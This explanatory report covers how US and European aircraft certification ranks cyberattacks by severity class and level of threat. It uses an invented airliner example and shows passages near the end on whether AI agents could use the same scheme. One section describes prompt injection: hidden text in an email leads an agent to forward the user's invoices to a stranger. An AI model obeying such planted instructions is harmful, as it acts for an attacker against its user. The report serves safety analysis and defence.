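# Severity classes for cyberattacks in aircraft certification, and whether AI agents could use the same scheme

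## What is a failure condition, and why do aircraft rules now cover cyberattacks?

A government regulator must certify an aircraft's design before an airline may carry passengers in it. Engineers rank each way a system can go wrong by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, from no safety effect to catastrophic. The worse the effect, the less likely the fault must be and the more carefully the makers must build the system. Over roughly the past two decades, regulators in the United States and Europe have applied the same scale to deliberate electronic attacks, so an attack that could bring down an airliner calls for stronger and better-proven protection than one that could only add to the crew's workload. People now let AI systems send email, run code and spend money for them, and these systems can do harm through their own errors or because an attacker has steered them. Could that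 harm be ranked in the same way to decide which safeguards a system needs? The answer depends on the details of the aviation scheme and on whether it works well even for aircraft.

### The five severity classes

A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures have on an aircraft and its occupants, whatever the cause. For example, ice in the probes, a power fault or a software error could each make the pilots lose every display of airspeed, and safety engineers treat that loss as one failure condition. Early in a design, they work out how each of the aircraft's functions could go wrong and assign a severity class to each resulting failure condition, a process called a functional hazard assessment. They list the loss of a function separately from false information, because a crew can see a blank screen and turn to the standby instrument but may believe a plausible wrong reading.

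The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) use the same five severity classes for large aeroplanes. The classes belong to section 25.1309, the general safety rule for aircraft systems, which has the same number in US and EU regulations. The FAA explains them in its 2024 advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, and EASA in AMC 25.1309. The table lists the effects in each class, the highest average probability the regulators accept, and the corresponding development assurance level (DAL).

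| Severity class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the flight crew | Effect on passengers and cabin crew | Accepted probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety or operation | None | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or function | Slightly more work | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or function | Discomfort, or significantly more work | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
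| Hazardous | Large loss of margin or function | Distress or overload, so that the crew may not do its tasks accurately or completely | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Usually loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacity | Multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |

Any one of the effects in a row is enough to put a failure condition in that class. A fault that overloads the pilots so much that nobody can rely on them is hazardous even if it injures no one. The figure for minor conditions is only a reference point, and applicants do not have to show by calculation that they meet it.

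The one-in-a-billion target looks like a measurement, but it rests on a rough piece of arithmetic that the regulators have always set out openly. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gives one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed, admittedly without much basis, that an airliner has around a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and shared the allowance equally among them:

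10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The target applies to each failure condition separately, and the probability limit for the whole aircraft is a hundred times higher. The rules also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition, regardless of the calculated probabilities.

The DAL column exists because some faults have no usable failure rate. Engineers can measure how quickly a pump wears out, but a programming error is present from the first day and causes a failure only when certain inputs trigger it. For software, complex electronics and system designs, regulators therefore look at how rigorously the developers worked. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a developer has to meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Severity mainly determines the level, though the system's architecture can lower it. If a catastrophe would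 require two independent items to fail, the development standard ARP4754B lets the applicant build both to level B, or one to A and the other to as low as C.

### Attacks, and why they have no failure rate

None of these safety processes was designed with attackers in mind. The published scope of *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), better known as DO-356A, says that existing safety processes "have not had to consider intentional disruption". The document comes from RTCA, a US standards body in which aircraft makers, airlines and regulators work together.

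Aviation calls the missing hazard intentional unauthorized electronic interaction, or IUEI. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed rule, takes its definition from an RTCA glossary. An IUEI is a circumstance or event that could affect the aircraft because a person has, without authority, accessed, used, disclosed, blocked, disrupted, altered or destroyed information or aircraft system interfaces. The definition includes malware and the effects of outside systems on the aircraft. The FAA lists many possible entry points, most of them ordinary, including maintenance laptops, USB devices, airport gate networks, satellite links, pilots' tablets and software that mechanics load in the field.

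The definition leaves out physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. The FAA leaves physical attacks, such as cutting a wire bundle or contaminating fuel, to other federal agencies. RTCA's scope for DO-356A includes forged data, so the definition seems to cover a false message that an aircraft system accepts as genuine, but not noise that drowns out a true message. Jamming can still be dangerous. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026) that the FAA had identified both spoofing and jamming as threats to flight routes but had not finished assessing the risks or the remedies.

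Aircraft rules cover an IUEI only if it could affect safety. The FAA's example is a device that processes passengers' credit card payments. Stealing card numbers from it does real damage, but airworthiness rules don't apply unless the device could also be used to reach systems that matter for flight.

Attacks fit badly into the probability column of the table. For a part, makers test many copies and airlines log hours and failures, which gives a failure rate that stays fairly steady from year to year. Engineers can then multiply the probabilities of independent failures. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

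An attacker chooses when and what to attack. Someone who has found a way into one channel may be able to use it on the other at the same time, so the two channels' failure probabilities can no longer be multiplied. An average over flight hours also can't describe the risk, because a software weakness is present in every copy. The chance of a successful attack may be close to zero the day before somebody discovers the weakness and high across a whole fleet the day after.

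There is also no record of successful attacks from which to estimate a rate. *Aviation Cybersecurity*, a July 2026 report by the audit office GAO, noted that nobody had reported a successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronics used to fly and monitor an aircraft. By a common statistical rule of thumb, N hours without a successful attack support, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the true rate is below about 3/N per hour. Supporting a rate below one in a billion per hour would take about three billion such hours, and even then only if future attackers resembled past ones. GAO gives a reason to doubt that they will, since growing connections between avionics and other systems create more openings for attack.

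For cyberattacks, EASA kept the severity scale but dropped the rate. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) defines risk as the combination of how severe the effect would be and how easily someone could attack "or, inversely, the difficulty of attacking". The severity classes come from section 1309 of each set of European specifications. An attack's effect on safety is called a threat condition, and it is rated on the same scale as the effects of broken parts.

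### From special conditions to general rules

The FAA had to address cyberattacks when it certified the Boeing 787, whose systems were far more networked than those of earlier airliners. It found that its existing rules did not cover the weaknesses this created, so it issued special conditions, which are rules written for one design when the general regulations do not cover a novel feature. RTCA set up its security committee, SC-216, on 26 June 2007 because Boeing had asked for guidance on complying with these conditions. Before then, according to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 216 Aeronautical Information Systems Security* (2026), each applicant had to reach its own understanding with each regulator, and the results could be inconsistent and unfair.

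Since the 787, the FAA has issued such conditions for every new transport category airplane (broadly, airliners and larger business jets) and for relevant changes to older ones. They generally require the applicant to isolate or protect the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access, to prevent malicious or accidental changes to anything the aircraft needs to fly safely, and to give operators procedures that keep the protection working. The FAA counted 68 sets between 2013 and 2022. Each took about 170 hours of staff time and cost the agency $13,498 on average, so a general rule would save it only about $92,000 a year. The FAA was more concerned that rules written project by project would become inconsistent with each other and with those of other countries.

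In December 2014 the FAA's standing advisory committee agreed to recommend something better, and formed a working group of American and international experts from industry and government. The group made unanimous recommendations in August 2016. For large aeroplanes it proposed two short paragraphs. The first would require applicants to protect systems from IUEI that may harm safety, by showing that they have identified, assessed and where necessary mitigated the security risks. The second would require them to supply instructions for keeping the protections in place. Two years later Congress told the FAA to consider the group's advice.

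EASA, whose staff had sat in the working group, adopted rules first. It published a proposal in February 2019 and a final decision, 2020/006/R, on 1 July 2020. The decision put the group's wording almost directly into the European specifications, as CS 25.1319 for large aeroplanes, with parallel provisions for small aeroplanes, rotorcraft, engines and propellers. It also included AMC 20-42, which gives guidance on how to comply.

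The FAA published its own proposal in the Federal Register on 21 August 2024. It would add a section 25.1319 for transport airplanes and matching paragraphs for engines and propellers. The FAA left out small airplanes and rotorcraft because it considered existing rules sufficient for them. Much as under special conditions, applicants would have to identify and assess the risks from all intentional unauthorized electronic interactions (IUEI), mitigate them "as necessary for safety, functionality, and continued airworthiness", and prepare the instructions that operators need.

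Neither the proposed text nor the wording that the working group recommended mentions catastrophic or hazardous effects. Severity appears in the supporting documents instead. In the explanation accompanying its proposal, the FAA expects applicants to assess the severity of each threat condition, as they already did under special conditions. EASA points to the severity classes in AMC 20-42, which is an acceptable means of compliance, meaning that an applicant may propose another way if EASA agrees. Matching protection to severity is therefore the accepted route to approval and the one that industry uses, but the law itself requires only that applicants deal with the risks adequately.

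### Is the American rule final?

It was not in force in early July 2026, and the safest reading is that it remains a proposal in December 2026.

The FAA had meant to finish the rule sooner. At a joint meeting of RTCA's committee and its European counterpart in September 2025, an FAA official described the rule as on track for March 2026 (RTCA, 2025). At the December meeting, the FAA cited the government shutdown but still planned to introduce the rule late in the first quarter of 2026 (RTCA, 2025). A new advisory circular, AC 20-200, was to come out alongside it.

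On 1 June 2026, the FAA published another set of cybersecurity special conditions in the Federal Register. *Special Conditions* (2026), number 25-892-SC, covers a Honeywell modification that would connect previously isolated electronics on the Boeing 757-200 to outside networks. The FAA repeated that existing regulations "did not anticipate these networked airplane-system architectures". It skipped advance public comment because it had published the same substance several times before and received no substantive replies.

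That notice alone does not settle whether the new rule had come in. Honeywell applied in March 2025, and the FAA normally holds a modification to the rules in effect on the date of application, so Honeywell's modification might have needed special conditions even after a new rule came in. The FAA had also said that it would occasionally still need them. *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, reported on the same day as the notice that the FAA had not yet sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the FAA had classed the proposal as not "significant", and such rules usually do not need that office's review.

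The regulations themselves are better evidence. In the government's continuously updated online edition, eCFR (2026), which included amendments up to 6 July 2026, the general equipment rules for transport airplanes still ended at 25.1317, with no 25.1319. The FAA could have published a final rule in the months since, but its target dates had already slipped, so they don't show whether it did.

The delay also affects Canada and Brazil. At the December 2025 meeting, Canada's regulator said that it would add the American rule to its own airworthiness manual, perhaps within six months of publication, and that it was following EASA's guidance in the meantime. Brazil's regulator said that it would keep using special conditions and consider the American rule once it took effect. The practical difference for manufacturers is smaller than the legal one, because the FAA expects the proposed rule to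 require what special conditions already require, and it already accepts the RTCA standards as a way of showing compliance.

### Which standard does what

RTCA publishes each of those standards under a number beginning with DO, and the European body EUROCAE publishes an equivalent under a number beginning with ED. Both bodies sell the standards (EUROCAE charges non-members €205 for the process standard alone), so much of what outsiders know about their content comes from regulators' texts, committee minutes and published research.

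| US document | European twin | What it covers | Current version and next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-326B | ED-202B | The process: the security activities and evidence that certification needs | October 2024; replaced DO-326A/ED-202A of 2014 |
| DO-356A | ED-203A | The methods for carrying out that process | June 2018; DO-356B planned for March 2029 |
| DO-355A | ED-204A | Keeping the protections working on aircraft in service | 2020; DO-355B planned for September 2027 |
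| RR-003 | ER-042 | Clarifications of the process and methods standards | July 2026 |

DO-326B made modest changes to DO-326A. EUROCAE's *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) improved the discussion of the security process in one section and the treatment of change impact analysis, and added an appendix questionnaire for that analysis. Change impact analysis determines whether modifying an already approved aircraft affects its security, and how much of the assessment the applicant must therefore redo. EUROCAE's list of main changes includes none to how attacks receive a severity class, so accounts of the 2014 edition are probably still accurate on that point, though the list may leave out smaller changes.

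Regulators have been slower than the committees. AMC 20-42, which EASA issued in 2020, recognises the 2014 process standard and the 2018 methods standard. In September 2025 EASA told the joint committee that it was updating the text to recognise ED-202B, but gave no date. When Vasileios Papageorgiou announced the new clarifying report on EASA's website (*ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*, 2026), the list of recognised standards still included ED-202A.

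The clarifying report was written because companies were interpreting the methods standard, DO-356A, differently. It answers industry's frequent questions about applying DO-326B and DO-356A, and includes longer papers on the harder topics. In December 2025, one committee member wanted open consultation on the report, as for a full standard, because EASA might refer to it, but another pointed out that it contained no new requirements. Changes to the accepted method are to go into DO-356B, so DO-356A, which dates from 2018, will stay in use until at least 2029.

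### AI agents and the appeal of the aviation model

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, code or payments. A person might ask one to sort an inbox, book a trip within a budget, or find and fix a fault in a program, and the agent works out the steps for itself. This is a separate matter from AI on board aircraft, for which EASA has rules of its own in preparation. (In December 2025 EASA told the joint committee that its AI proposal did not yet cover cybersecurity.)

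Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a code comment, so that the model acts for the attacker. An agent asked to summarise the day's messages could come across a line telling it to forward the user's invoices to a stranger, and do so. The attacker doesn't need a password or have to break into a computer. Language models receive the user's instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text, and developers have found no fully reliable way to make a model follow the user's instructions without also following instructions hidden in the material.

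People who want rules for such systems often borrow from industries where mistakes can kill people. One example is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms made the idea familiar. In civil aircraft certification, the applicant mostly shows compliance requirement by requirement instead. But aircraft certification also has a prior agreement on how bad each outcome is and how much proof it requires, which a safety case needs and cannot supply itself.

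The other attraction of the aviation scale is that engineers rank effects before they consider causes. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of its accounts, the loss is the same whether the model misread its instructions or a stranger's hidden text triggered the deletion, so an aircraft engineer would give both the same class.

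## How does an attack receive a severity class?

An attack receives the same severity class as its effect on the aircraft, and safety engineers have usually classified that effect already. For example, if altered software would show both pilots the same false reading, and the safety engineers' functional hazard assessment lists that false reading as catastrophic, the attack is classified as catastrophic too. Security analysts therefore spend most of their effort finding effects that are missing from the assessment and working out how an attacker could cause each effect.

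Under EASA's text, the applicant first describes the surroundings in which the aircraft will operate, then identifies what someone might attack and by which paths. The applicant next assesses what a successful attack would do to safety, and after that judges how easily the attack could succeed. *Incorporating DO-326A security airworthiness into software-development life cycle* (Camacho, 2022) describes much the same order in the process standard, and relates the first security risk assessment to the functional hazard assessment. This is a second-hand account of a standard that must be bought, and Camacho works for a company that sells software testing tools, but the account agrees with EASA's text.

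### Scope, assets and entry points

ASTM, a standards organisation, published much of the vocabulary in its *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* (2023). ASTM wrote it for small aeroplanes and meant it to work without the other standards, but it refers readers to DO-356A for more on threat conditions and threat scenarios. Its terms are therefore probably close to those airliner manufacturers use.

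The analyst starts by drawing a security perimeter, the boundary between the aircraft's own systems and everything outside that interacts with them. The security environment is the set of assumptions about the people, organisations and systems outside the perimeter. For example, the analyst might assume that only trained mechanics handle a maintenance laptop. If the mechanics also use it to browse the web, any conclusion that rests on that assumption is in doubt.

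Assets are the parts of the aircraft that someone could attack or use in an attack, including functions, equipment, data and interfaces. A network gateway is an asset even if nobody on board would notice its loss, because an attacker may need to get through it to reach a more important asset.

The analyst finds the entry points by tracing how information crosses the perimeter. ASTM asks for the physical route, such as Wi-Fi or an Ethernet cable, and its direction. It also asks for the logical route, meaning which programs produce and use the data. Its examples of entry points include wireless links for passengers' devices, sockets that anyone can reach without special tools, and any means of loading software or databases. A new service over an existing cable also counts as an entry point. If information flows only outwards, the applicant can write a short statement that the security requirements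 don't apply.

An effect gets a severity class only if it falls within the scope of the analysis. ASTM leaves out satellite navigation, ground beacons and the broadcasts by which aircraft report their positions, on the grounds that other rules cover those services. The FAA, writing about airliners, lists GPS data as a possible source of vulnerability. Two competent analysts could therefore start with different lists of what to assess. *Enhancing Airworthiness Security* (Hechelmann and Mannchen, 2025) found that engineers often leave the scope in text documents or define it too abstractly to be much use, and that it frequently doesn't match the security standards.

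### From failure condition to threat condition

A threat condition differs from a failure condition only in its cause. Under ASTM's practice, the applicant must identify threat conditions by considering the effect on each affected function and relating that effect to the severity in the safety documents, such as the functional hazard assessment. Ansys teaches users of its aircraft security analysis software to import the failure conditions before identifying the threat conditions.

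The transfer is reasonable because the class measures harm regardless of cause. The transfer also saves the applicant from arguing twice with the regulator about how bad the effect is. But the safety engineers made their list with accidents in mind, so the security analyst has to check it for several gaps.

Integrity means that information is accurate and complete. The safety list already has separate entries for false information. By default, software from the toolmaker No Magic creates one threat condition each for the loss of availability, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity deserves more attention in a security analysis than in a safety analysis, because a faulty sensor often produces a frozen or impossible value that designers' checks can catch, while an attacker who knows the checks can choose values that pass them.

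The FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014), its guidance on electronic flight displays, shows how much this can change the class. The FAA separates errors that the system flags or the crew can easily spot from misleading information that the crew takes to be correct. It then gives example classes from aircraft it has already certified:

| Information | The primary displays lose it | Both pilots' displays show it wrongly |
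|---|---|---|
| Attitude (pitch and bank) | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Altitude | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Airspeed | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic, if the stall or overspeed warning is lost too |
| Heading | Major, if an independent basic compass still works | Major to hazardous |
| Vertical speed | Major | Major |

A believable error in attitude or altitude is at least one severity class worse than a blank screen, but for vertical speed the two failures receive the same class. The analyst therefore can't assume that false data is always worse, and has to consider how the crew uses each piece of information.

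The safety list has no equivalent of a confidentiality breach, because a leaked secret does not affect the aircraft by itself. The theft of a password or signing key matters because it can help an attacker cause some other effect, and the severity class is based on that effect.

Classing each system on its own can also miss the effects of an attack that spreads from one system to another. The FAA's proposed rule would therefore require applicants to consider systems "separately and in relation to other systems". The FAA notes that an attack on engine or propeller systems could also corrupt the crew's displays and the health data that airlines use to decide on maintenance. So the analyst follows the data to every place where a person or another system relies on it, and assigns the severity class based on the worst effect found.

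The analyst also has to check what the safety engineers assumed would still be working. The FAA classes misleading attitude on one pilot's display as hazardous, but as catastrophic if the standby instrument has also failed, since the crew may then be unable to tell which display is right. It wants designers to keep the alert for a wrong value independent of the processor that produced the value. This protects against a chance fault, but an attacker who can reach both processors may falsify the value and silence the alert. That is a different threat condition, probably with a higher severity class.

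Once the analyst has identified the threat conditions, the next step is to write threat scenarios. A threat scenario describes in full who carries out an attack, by what path, which weaknesses they exploit, under what operating conditions, and which threat condition results. ASTM requires at least one scenario for every threat condition, so the analyst works backwards from each effect to the ways an attack could cause it, and a severe effect stays on the list even if nobody has yet thought of a way to cause it. A threat condition may have several scenarios, which all share its severity class but differ in how hard they would be to carry out.

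### An invented example

This example uses an invented airliner. Its cabin server provides passenger Wi-Fi and runs the seat-back screens. A gateway connects the cabin network to the avionics network so that the moving map can show the aircraft's position and height. Each pilot has a primary flight display, with a standby instrument between the two displays. Both primary displays run the same software, which mechanics load from a maintenance laptop.

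The passengers' phones, the laptop and the software supplier's computers are outside the perimeter. The entry points are the Wi-Fi, the seat sockets and the maintenance connection. The gateway has to be an asset because it stands between the passengers and the flight displays. *SysML4Sec* (Hintze, Santin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the FAA's special conditions for the Boeing 787, which addressed the same boundary. They required the design to prevent any harmful change to the aircraft control systems from anywhere in the passenger network.

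| Threat condition | One possible route | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers lose entertainment and Wi-Fi | A passenger crashes the cabin server over the Wi-Fi | No safety effect |
| One pilot's primary display goes blank | An attacker gets through the gateway and floods the display with data | Major |
| Both pilots' primary displays show the same false attitude | Someone alters the display software before a mechanic loads it | Catastrophic |

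Losing the entertainment system inconveniences passengers, and that effect on passengers defines the lowest severity class. The FAA's display guidance does not cover this loss. The nearest public precedent is the card payment device, which the FAA normally leaves outside airworthiness rules. The class would rise if the cabin crew also needed the entertainment server for announcements, because losing it would then add to their work.

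This class applies to the effect of an attack, not to the server itself. An attacker who takes over the server and uses it to get through the gateway has not yet caused a serious effect. If the attack then reaches a flight display, the scenario takes the class of the effect there. A manufacturer that labelled the whole server "no safety effect" would miss its most important risk, that an attacker could use it to reach the flight display.

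Classifying the blank display takes more judgement, because the FAA gives no example for the loss of a single primary display. It classes the loss of all primary attitude displays as major to hazardous, and losing one can't be worse than losing all of them. It also classes the loss of the standby displays as major, so losing a backup can be major even while the main displays work. Major is a cautious choice for the blank display. An applicant might argue for minor if the other displays took over at once, but the FAA also tells applicants to consider whether the crew could control the aircraft after losing attitude information on one side during takeoff.

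The line between major and hazardous has large practical effects. Under ASTM's practice for small aeroplanes, if no threat condition is worse than major, the applicant records a preliminary assessment and can skip the remaining security work, as long as the assessment's assumptions remain true. EASA is stricter about large aeroplanes, where it says a major effect may be unacceptable, depending on the threat. It says the same risk may be acceptable on a large helicopter.

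The FAA lists false attitude on both primary displays as catastrophic. Pilots could look outside on a clear day, but in cloud they depend on the instruments, and a false horizon could lead them to roll a level aircraft into a dive. The standby instrument would still be correct, but the FAA describes it as a third source for settling disagreements between the primary displays. In this case both primary displays show the same false attitude, so the pilots would see two wrong readings and one correct one.

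A safety engineer would already know that a programming error in the shared software could cause the same effect, and would require the software to be developed to level A. That makes such an error unlikely when the software leaves the developer, but it does not by itself stop someone from replacing the file afterwards. The security analyst therefore has to add file replacement as another possible cause, even though the effect and its class were already on the list.

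All of these classes would be provisional. The FAA says its examples do not replace an assessment of the actual aircraft, and it must agree with the applicant's classes before it accepts the assessment. Laboratory, simulator or flight tests may settle disagreements about how a crew would cope.

### What goes back to the safety engineers

Protecting an aircraft changes its design, so the analysis also covers the protection. EASA expects applicants to add protection and reassess until every remaining risk is acceptable, and ASTM expects them to consider what happens if the protection fails.

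Suppose the manufacturer of the invented airliner makes the displays reject any software without the supplier's digital signature. This blocks the simplest version of the altered-software attack. But if an error in the signature check made both displays reject genuine software, the pilots would lose all their primary attitude displays, a failure classed as major to hazardous. The safety engineers have to add that failure to their assessment, and they may ask for a design that keeps the old software until the display has accepted the new version. That design also needs a security assessment, since an attacker might try to make the display return to an old version with a known weakness.

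A new feature can also change the classes. If an airline wanted the cabin server to send weather pictures to the pilots, information would start to flow inwards through the gateway. Losing the films would still have no safety effect, but corrupting the server could now mislead the crew, a new threat condition that both teams would have to assess. The FAA classes its closest example, misleading weather radar information, as major. ASTM requires applicants to examine changed data flows, even where the wiring stays the same, because they can introduce new threat conditions.

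### Published applications

Much of the published work on carrying out these steps comes from Hamburg University of Technology, where researchers want engineers to record the security analysis in the same computer model as the aircraft's design. *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process*, a 2024 conference paper by Blecken, Hintze and God, examines what happens when the analysis passes from the people who design a system to those who write its software. The paper compares the standards but does not model an aircraft system. It derives eleven requirements for a better process, six from the standards and five for engineers who work with computer models.

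They found that the aviation standards specify how ordinary requirements and development levels pass between system designers and software teams, but don't describe the flow of security information in comparable detail. DO-178C, the software standard, has no security objectives. DO-356A has 39 objectives for security assurance, 32 of which apply to individual software or hardware items. Some overlap with work that software teams already do. Others, such as searching for vulnerabilities and testing the software or hardware as an attacker would, have no equivalent in DO-178C, so teams have to add them.

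Blecken and colleagues make it mandatory to pass on the security requirements and the assurance level, but optional to pass on the threat scenarios. Making the scenarios optional may be too lenient, because a programmer told only to check a signature may not think of an attacker who loads an old but correctly signed version. The scenario would explain what the check is for. Their requirement that information flow both ways is easier to defend, since programmers often discover things about a design that its planners did not know.

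A related 2024 paper, *Airworthiness Security Methods*, does model a system: a passenger seat controller connected to the entertainment system so that passengers can adjust the seat from it. The paper presents a way to link each step of an attack to the component where it happens, so that the modelling software can highlight the whole path on the design drawing. According to the paper, no earlier method did this. The link should help most when a design changes, because an engineer who moves a connection can see which attack paths ran through it.

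By 2025 Hintze and colleagues in Hamburg had an eight-step workflow. They begin with the aircraft's functions, before anyone has chosen the equipment. For each function they make a table of threat conditions and rate the effects on crew and passengers, taking the phase of flight into account. They then draw attack paths through the planned systems and write requirements for the risks they can't accept. After the system engineers have added protection, the security engineers revise the scenarios and rate them again. The first severity ratings are therefore made early enough to influence the design, at the same stage as the safety engineers' ratings.

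The worked examples come mostly from the cabin. Besides the Hamburg seat controller, Hechelmann and Mannchen use a cabin system to demonstrate their method for defining scope, and No Magic's manual uses the function of providing seats. Cabin systems make convenient examples because they have many connections and few secrets, but giving one the wrong class usually does little harm. The examples show that engineers can carry out the steps and keep them consistent with a design, but they are weak evidence that different teams would give the same class to a harder case, such as the single blank display.

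## How is the difficulty of an attack weighed against its severity?

For each threat scenario, the analyst judges how readily the attack could succeed. This graded judgement, called the level of threat, is used where failure analysis would use probability. The analyst then looks up the level of threat and the severity class in a table, which shows whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the designers add protection and the analyst scores the scenario again. The severity class normally stays the same, because protection makes a crash harder to cause without making it less deadly.

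### Why EASA dropped the word "probability"

EASA's first draft of AMC 20-42 still used the language of failure analysis. Under the draft, a major effect was unacceptable if the probability of a successful attack was too high. Rolls-Royce asked what the units were, what number marked the threshold, and whether the one-in-a-billion target still applied. EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2019-01* (2020), which collects the comments on the draft and the agency's replies, gives no number and refers the company to a table in the methods standard, ED-203A.

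Two trade associations wanted EASA to remove the word. The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), which represents American manufacturers, noted that engineers have no agreed handbook or test for calculating the chance of an attack. Its European counterpart, ASD, proposed "level of threat" instead, and EASA accepted the change. Other parts of aviation face the same problem. CANSO's *Safety Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Guide* (2023), written for air traffic control organisations, notes that threat assessment is replacing probability in some industries.

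A level of threat can go out of date. Lufthansa pointed out that about 40 years may pass between an aircraft's design and its retirement, and that 40 years earlier there had been no internet or Wi-Fi. It wanted manufacturers to test every system that could cause a catastrophe, whatever the risk assessment concluded. EASA refused, replying that nobody can foresee 40 years of threats and that manufacturers would deal with new ones while the aircraft was in service. The assessment at certification therefore covers only attacks known at the time.

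### How analysts score a route

In *Pen testing avionics under ED-203a* (2025), Alex Lomas of the security testing firm Pen Test Partners describes three factors that the analyst considers in the scoring. Preparation means are what the attacker has to know beforehand, from public information to insider knowledge. The window of opportunity is when the attack can work, which may be at any time or only in certain flight modes. Execution means are the skill and tools required, from a layperson with standard tools to an expert with purpose-built ones.

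These factors produce a protection score from 0 (no protection) to 30 (very high protection). A high score means a low level of threat. Lomas doesn't give the points for each answer or the cutoffs between threat levels.

The analyst has to score every pivot, meaning each place where an attacker who controls one component could use it to reach another. A single score for the whole aircraft would hide a poorly defended route.

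The list of factors varies between tools. No Magic's software, which its manual describes as following DO-326A, adds up scores for elapsed time, specialist expertise, knowledge of the component, window of opportunity and equipment. Time has no clear equivalent in Lomas's list. A component that a patient amateur could compromise in two years with ordinary tools might therefore be rated well protected under No Magic's list and poorly protected under Lomas's.

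None of these factors measures how many people would want to carry out the attack. Leaving that out is probably wise, because an analyst who guesses at motives can easily dismiss a real danger. Lufthansa warned EASA against assuming that attackers must be on board and would risk their own lives. Attackers could get in over the satellite link, or through malware on a passenger's laptop without the passenger knowing.

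In failure analysis, a fault that matters only during landing is less dangerous because it would have to occur in those few minutes, but an attacker can wait for the landing. Dan Johnson of Honeywell told the joint standards committee in 2017 that the attacker gets to choose the aircraft's mode. A narrow window of opportunity should therefore add to an attack's difficulty score only if something prevents the attacker, or malware left behind earlier, from waiting for it.

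### Which risks are acceptable

The full matrix is in ED-203A, and public sources show only part of it. In its comments to EASA, AIA said the matrix accepts minor effects at every level of threat. Lomas likewise writes that the method has to cover only systems whose failure would be major or worse. For major effects on a large aeroplane, EASA makes acceptability depend on the level of threat. The public sources don't give the limits for hazardous and catastrophic effects. No Magic's version of the matrix classes cases as acceptable, negotiable or unacceptable, so some may be left for the applicant to argue with the regulator.

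The limits also depend on the kind of aircraft. EASA gives the example of a major effect that may be acceptable on a large helicopter but not on a large aeroplane. AIA asked EASA to explain such differences and to publish a matrix for each kind of aircraft. EASA noted the request, but the final text has no such matrices. AIA also warned that a vague reference to "context" might lead companies to use more lenient matrices of their own. EASA kept the reference, citing the "safety continuum", the policy of matching the strictness of the rules to the kind of aircraft.

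This policy has a reasonable basis. According to its GlobalSpec catalogue entry, the first edition of DO-356 was not intended for rotorcraft or small aeroplanes. One objection to EASA's draft, filed under the FAA's name, was that it would impose airliner rules on rotorcraft at prohibitive cost. But EASA's example doesn't specify the level of threat above which a major effect becomes unacceptable for a helicopter, so each applicant has to settle that with the agency.

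The FAA and EASA also disagree about major effects. AMC 20-42 requires applicants to look for attacks that could create an "unsafe condition". In minutes from RTCA (2025), Stefan Schwindt of GE Aerospace said that the FAA applies that term only to hazardous and catastrophic cases, while EASA has extended it to "frequent" major ones. He feared that the difference could undo the agreement between their rules. The word "frequent" is also awkward for attacks, because it brings back the rate that EASA had removed.

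### Scoring the invented airliner

In the invented airliner, an attacker who got through the gateway from the cabin Wi-Fi could flood one pilot's primary display with data until it went blank, which is a major effect. Suppose the displays also accept new software from any computer on the avionics network, but only on the ground and after a mechanic has set a maintenance switch. The attacker could then load altered software that shows both pilots the same false attitude, which is a catastrophic effect.

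The numbers in this example are illustrative. A route scores up to ten points on each of Lomas's three factors, based on its most demanding step for that factor. The minimum total is 13 for major effects, 19 for hazardous effects and 25 for catastrophic effects, and there is no minimum for minor effects. The sums in the table list preparation first, then window, then execution.

| Attack from the cabin Wi-Fi | Score needed | No added protection | With a gateway filter | With the filter and signed software |
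|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank one primary display (major) | 13 | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, unacceptable | 6 + 2 + 7 = 15, acceptable | 6 + 2 + 7 = 15, acceptable |
| Falsify both primary displays (catastrophic) | 25 | 4 + 7 + 5 = 16, unacceptable | 6 + 7 + 7 = 20, unacceptable | 9 + 7 + 9 = 25, acceptable |

The filter lets data out to the moving map and blocks everything coming in. An attacker would need unpublished details of its design and the skill to find a mistake in it to get past it, so the preparation and execution scores rise. The window score doesn't change, because passengers can still use the Wi-Fi on every flight. The filter is enough protection against the blank display, but the false attitude needs more.

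With signed software, the displays reject any file without the supplier's digital signature, so an attacker has to steal the supplier's signing key or find an error in the signature check. Signing also protects against an altered file on the maintenance laptop, which the gateway filter can't stop because the file never passes through the gateway. The analyst would have to score the laptop route separately. Signing doesn't prevent the blank display, because an attacker can flood a display with data without installing new software.

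The last verdict in the table depends on the score for the second attack's window. The window gets seven points because mechanics seldom set the maintenance switch, but malware could remain on the cabin server for weeks until somebody does. An analyst who considered this might give the window only three points, and the total would fall from 25 to 21, which is unacceptable for a catastrophic effect. The manufacturer might then have the gateway block all cabin traffic whenever the switch is set, and the analyst would have to score the route again.

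### The 2017 dispute over methods

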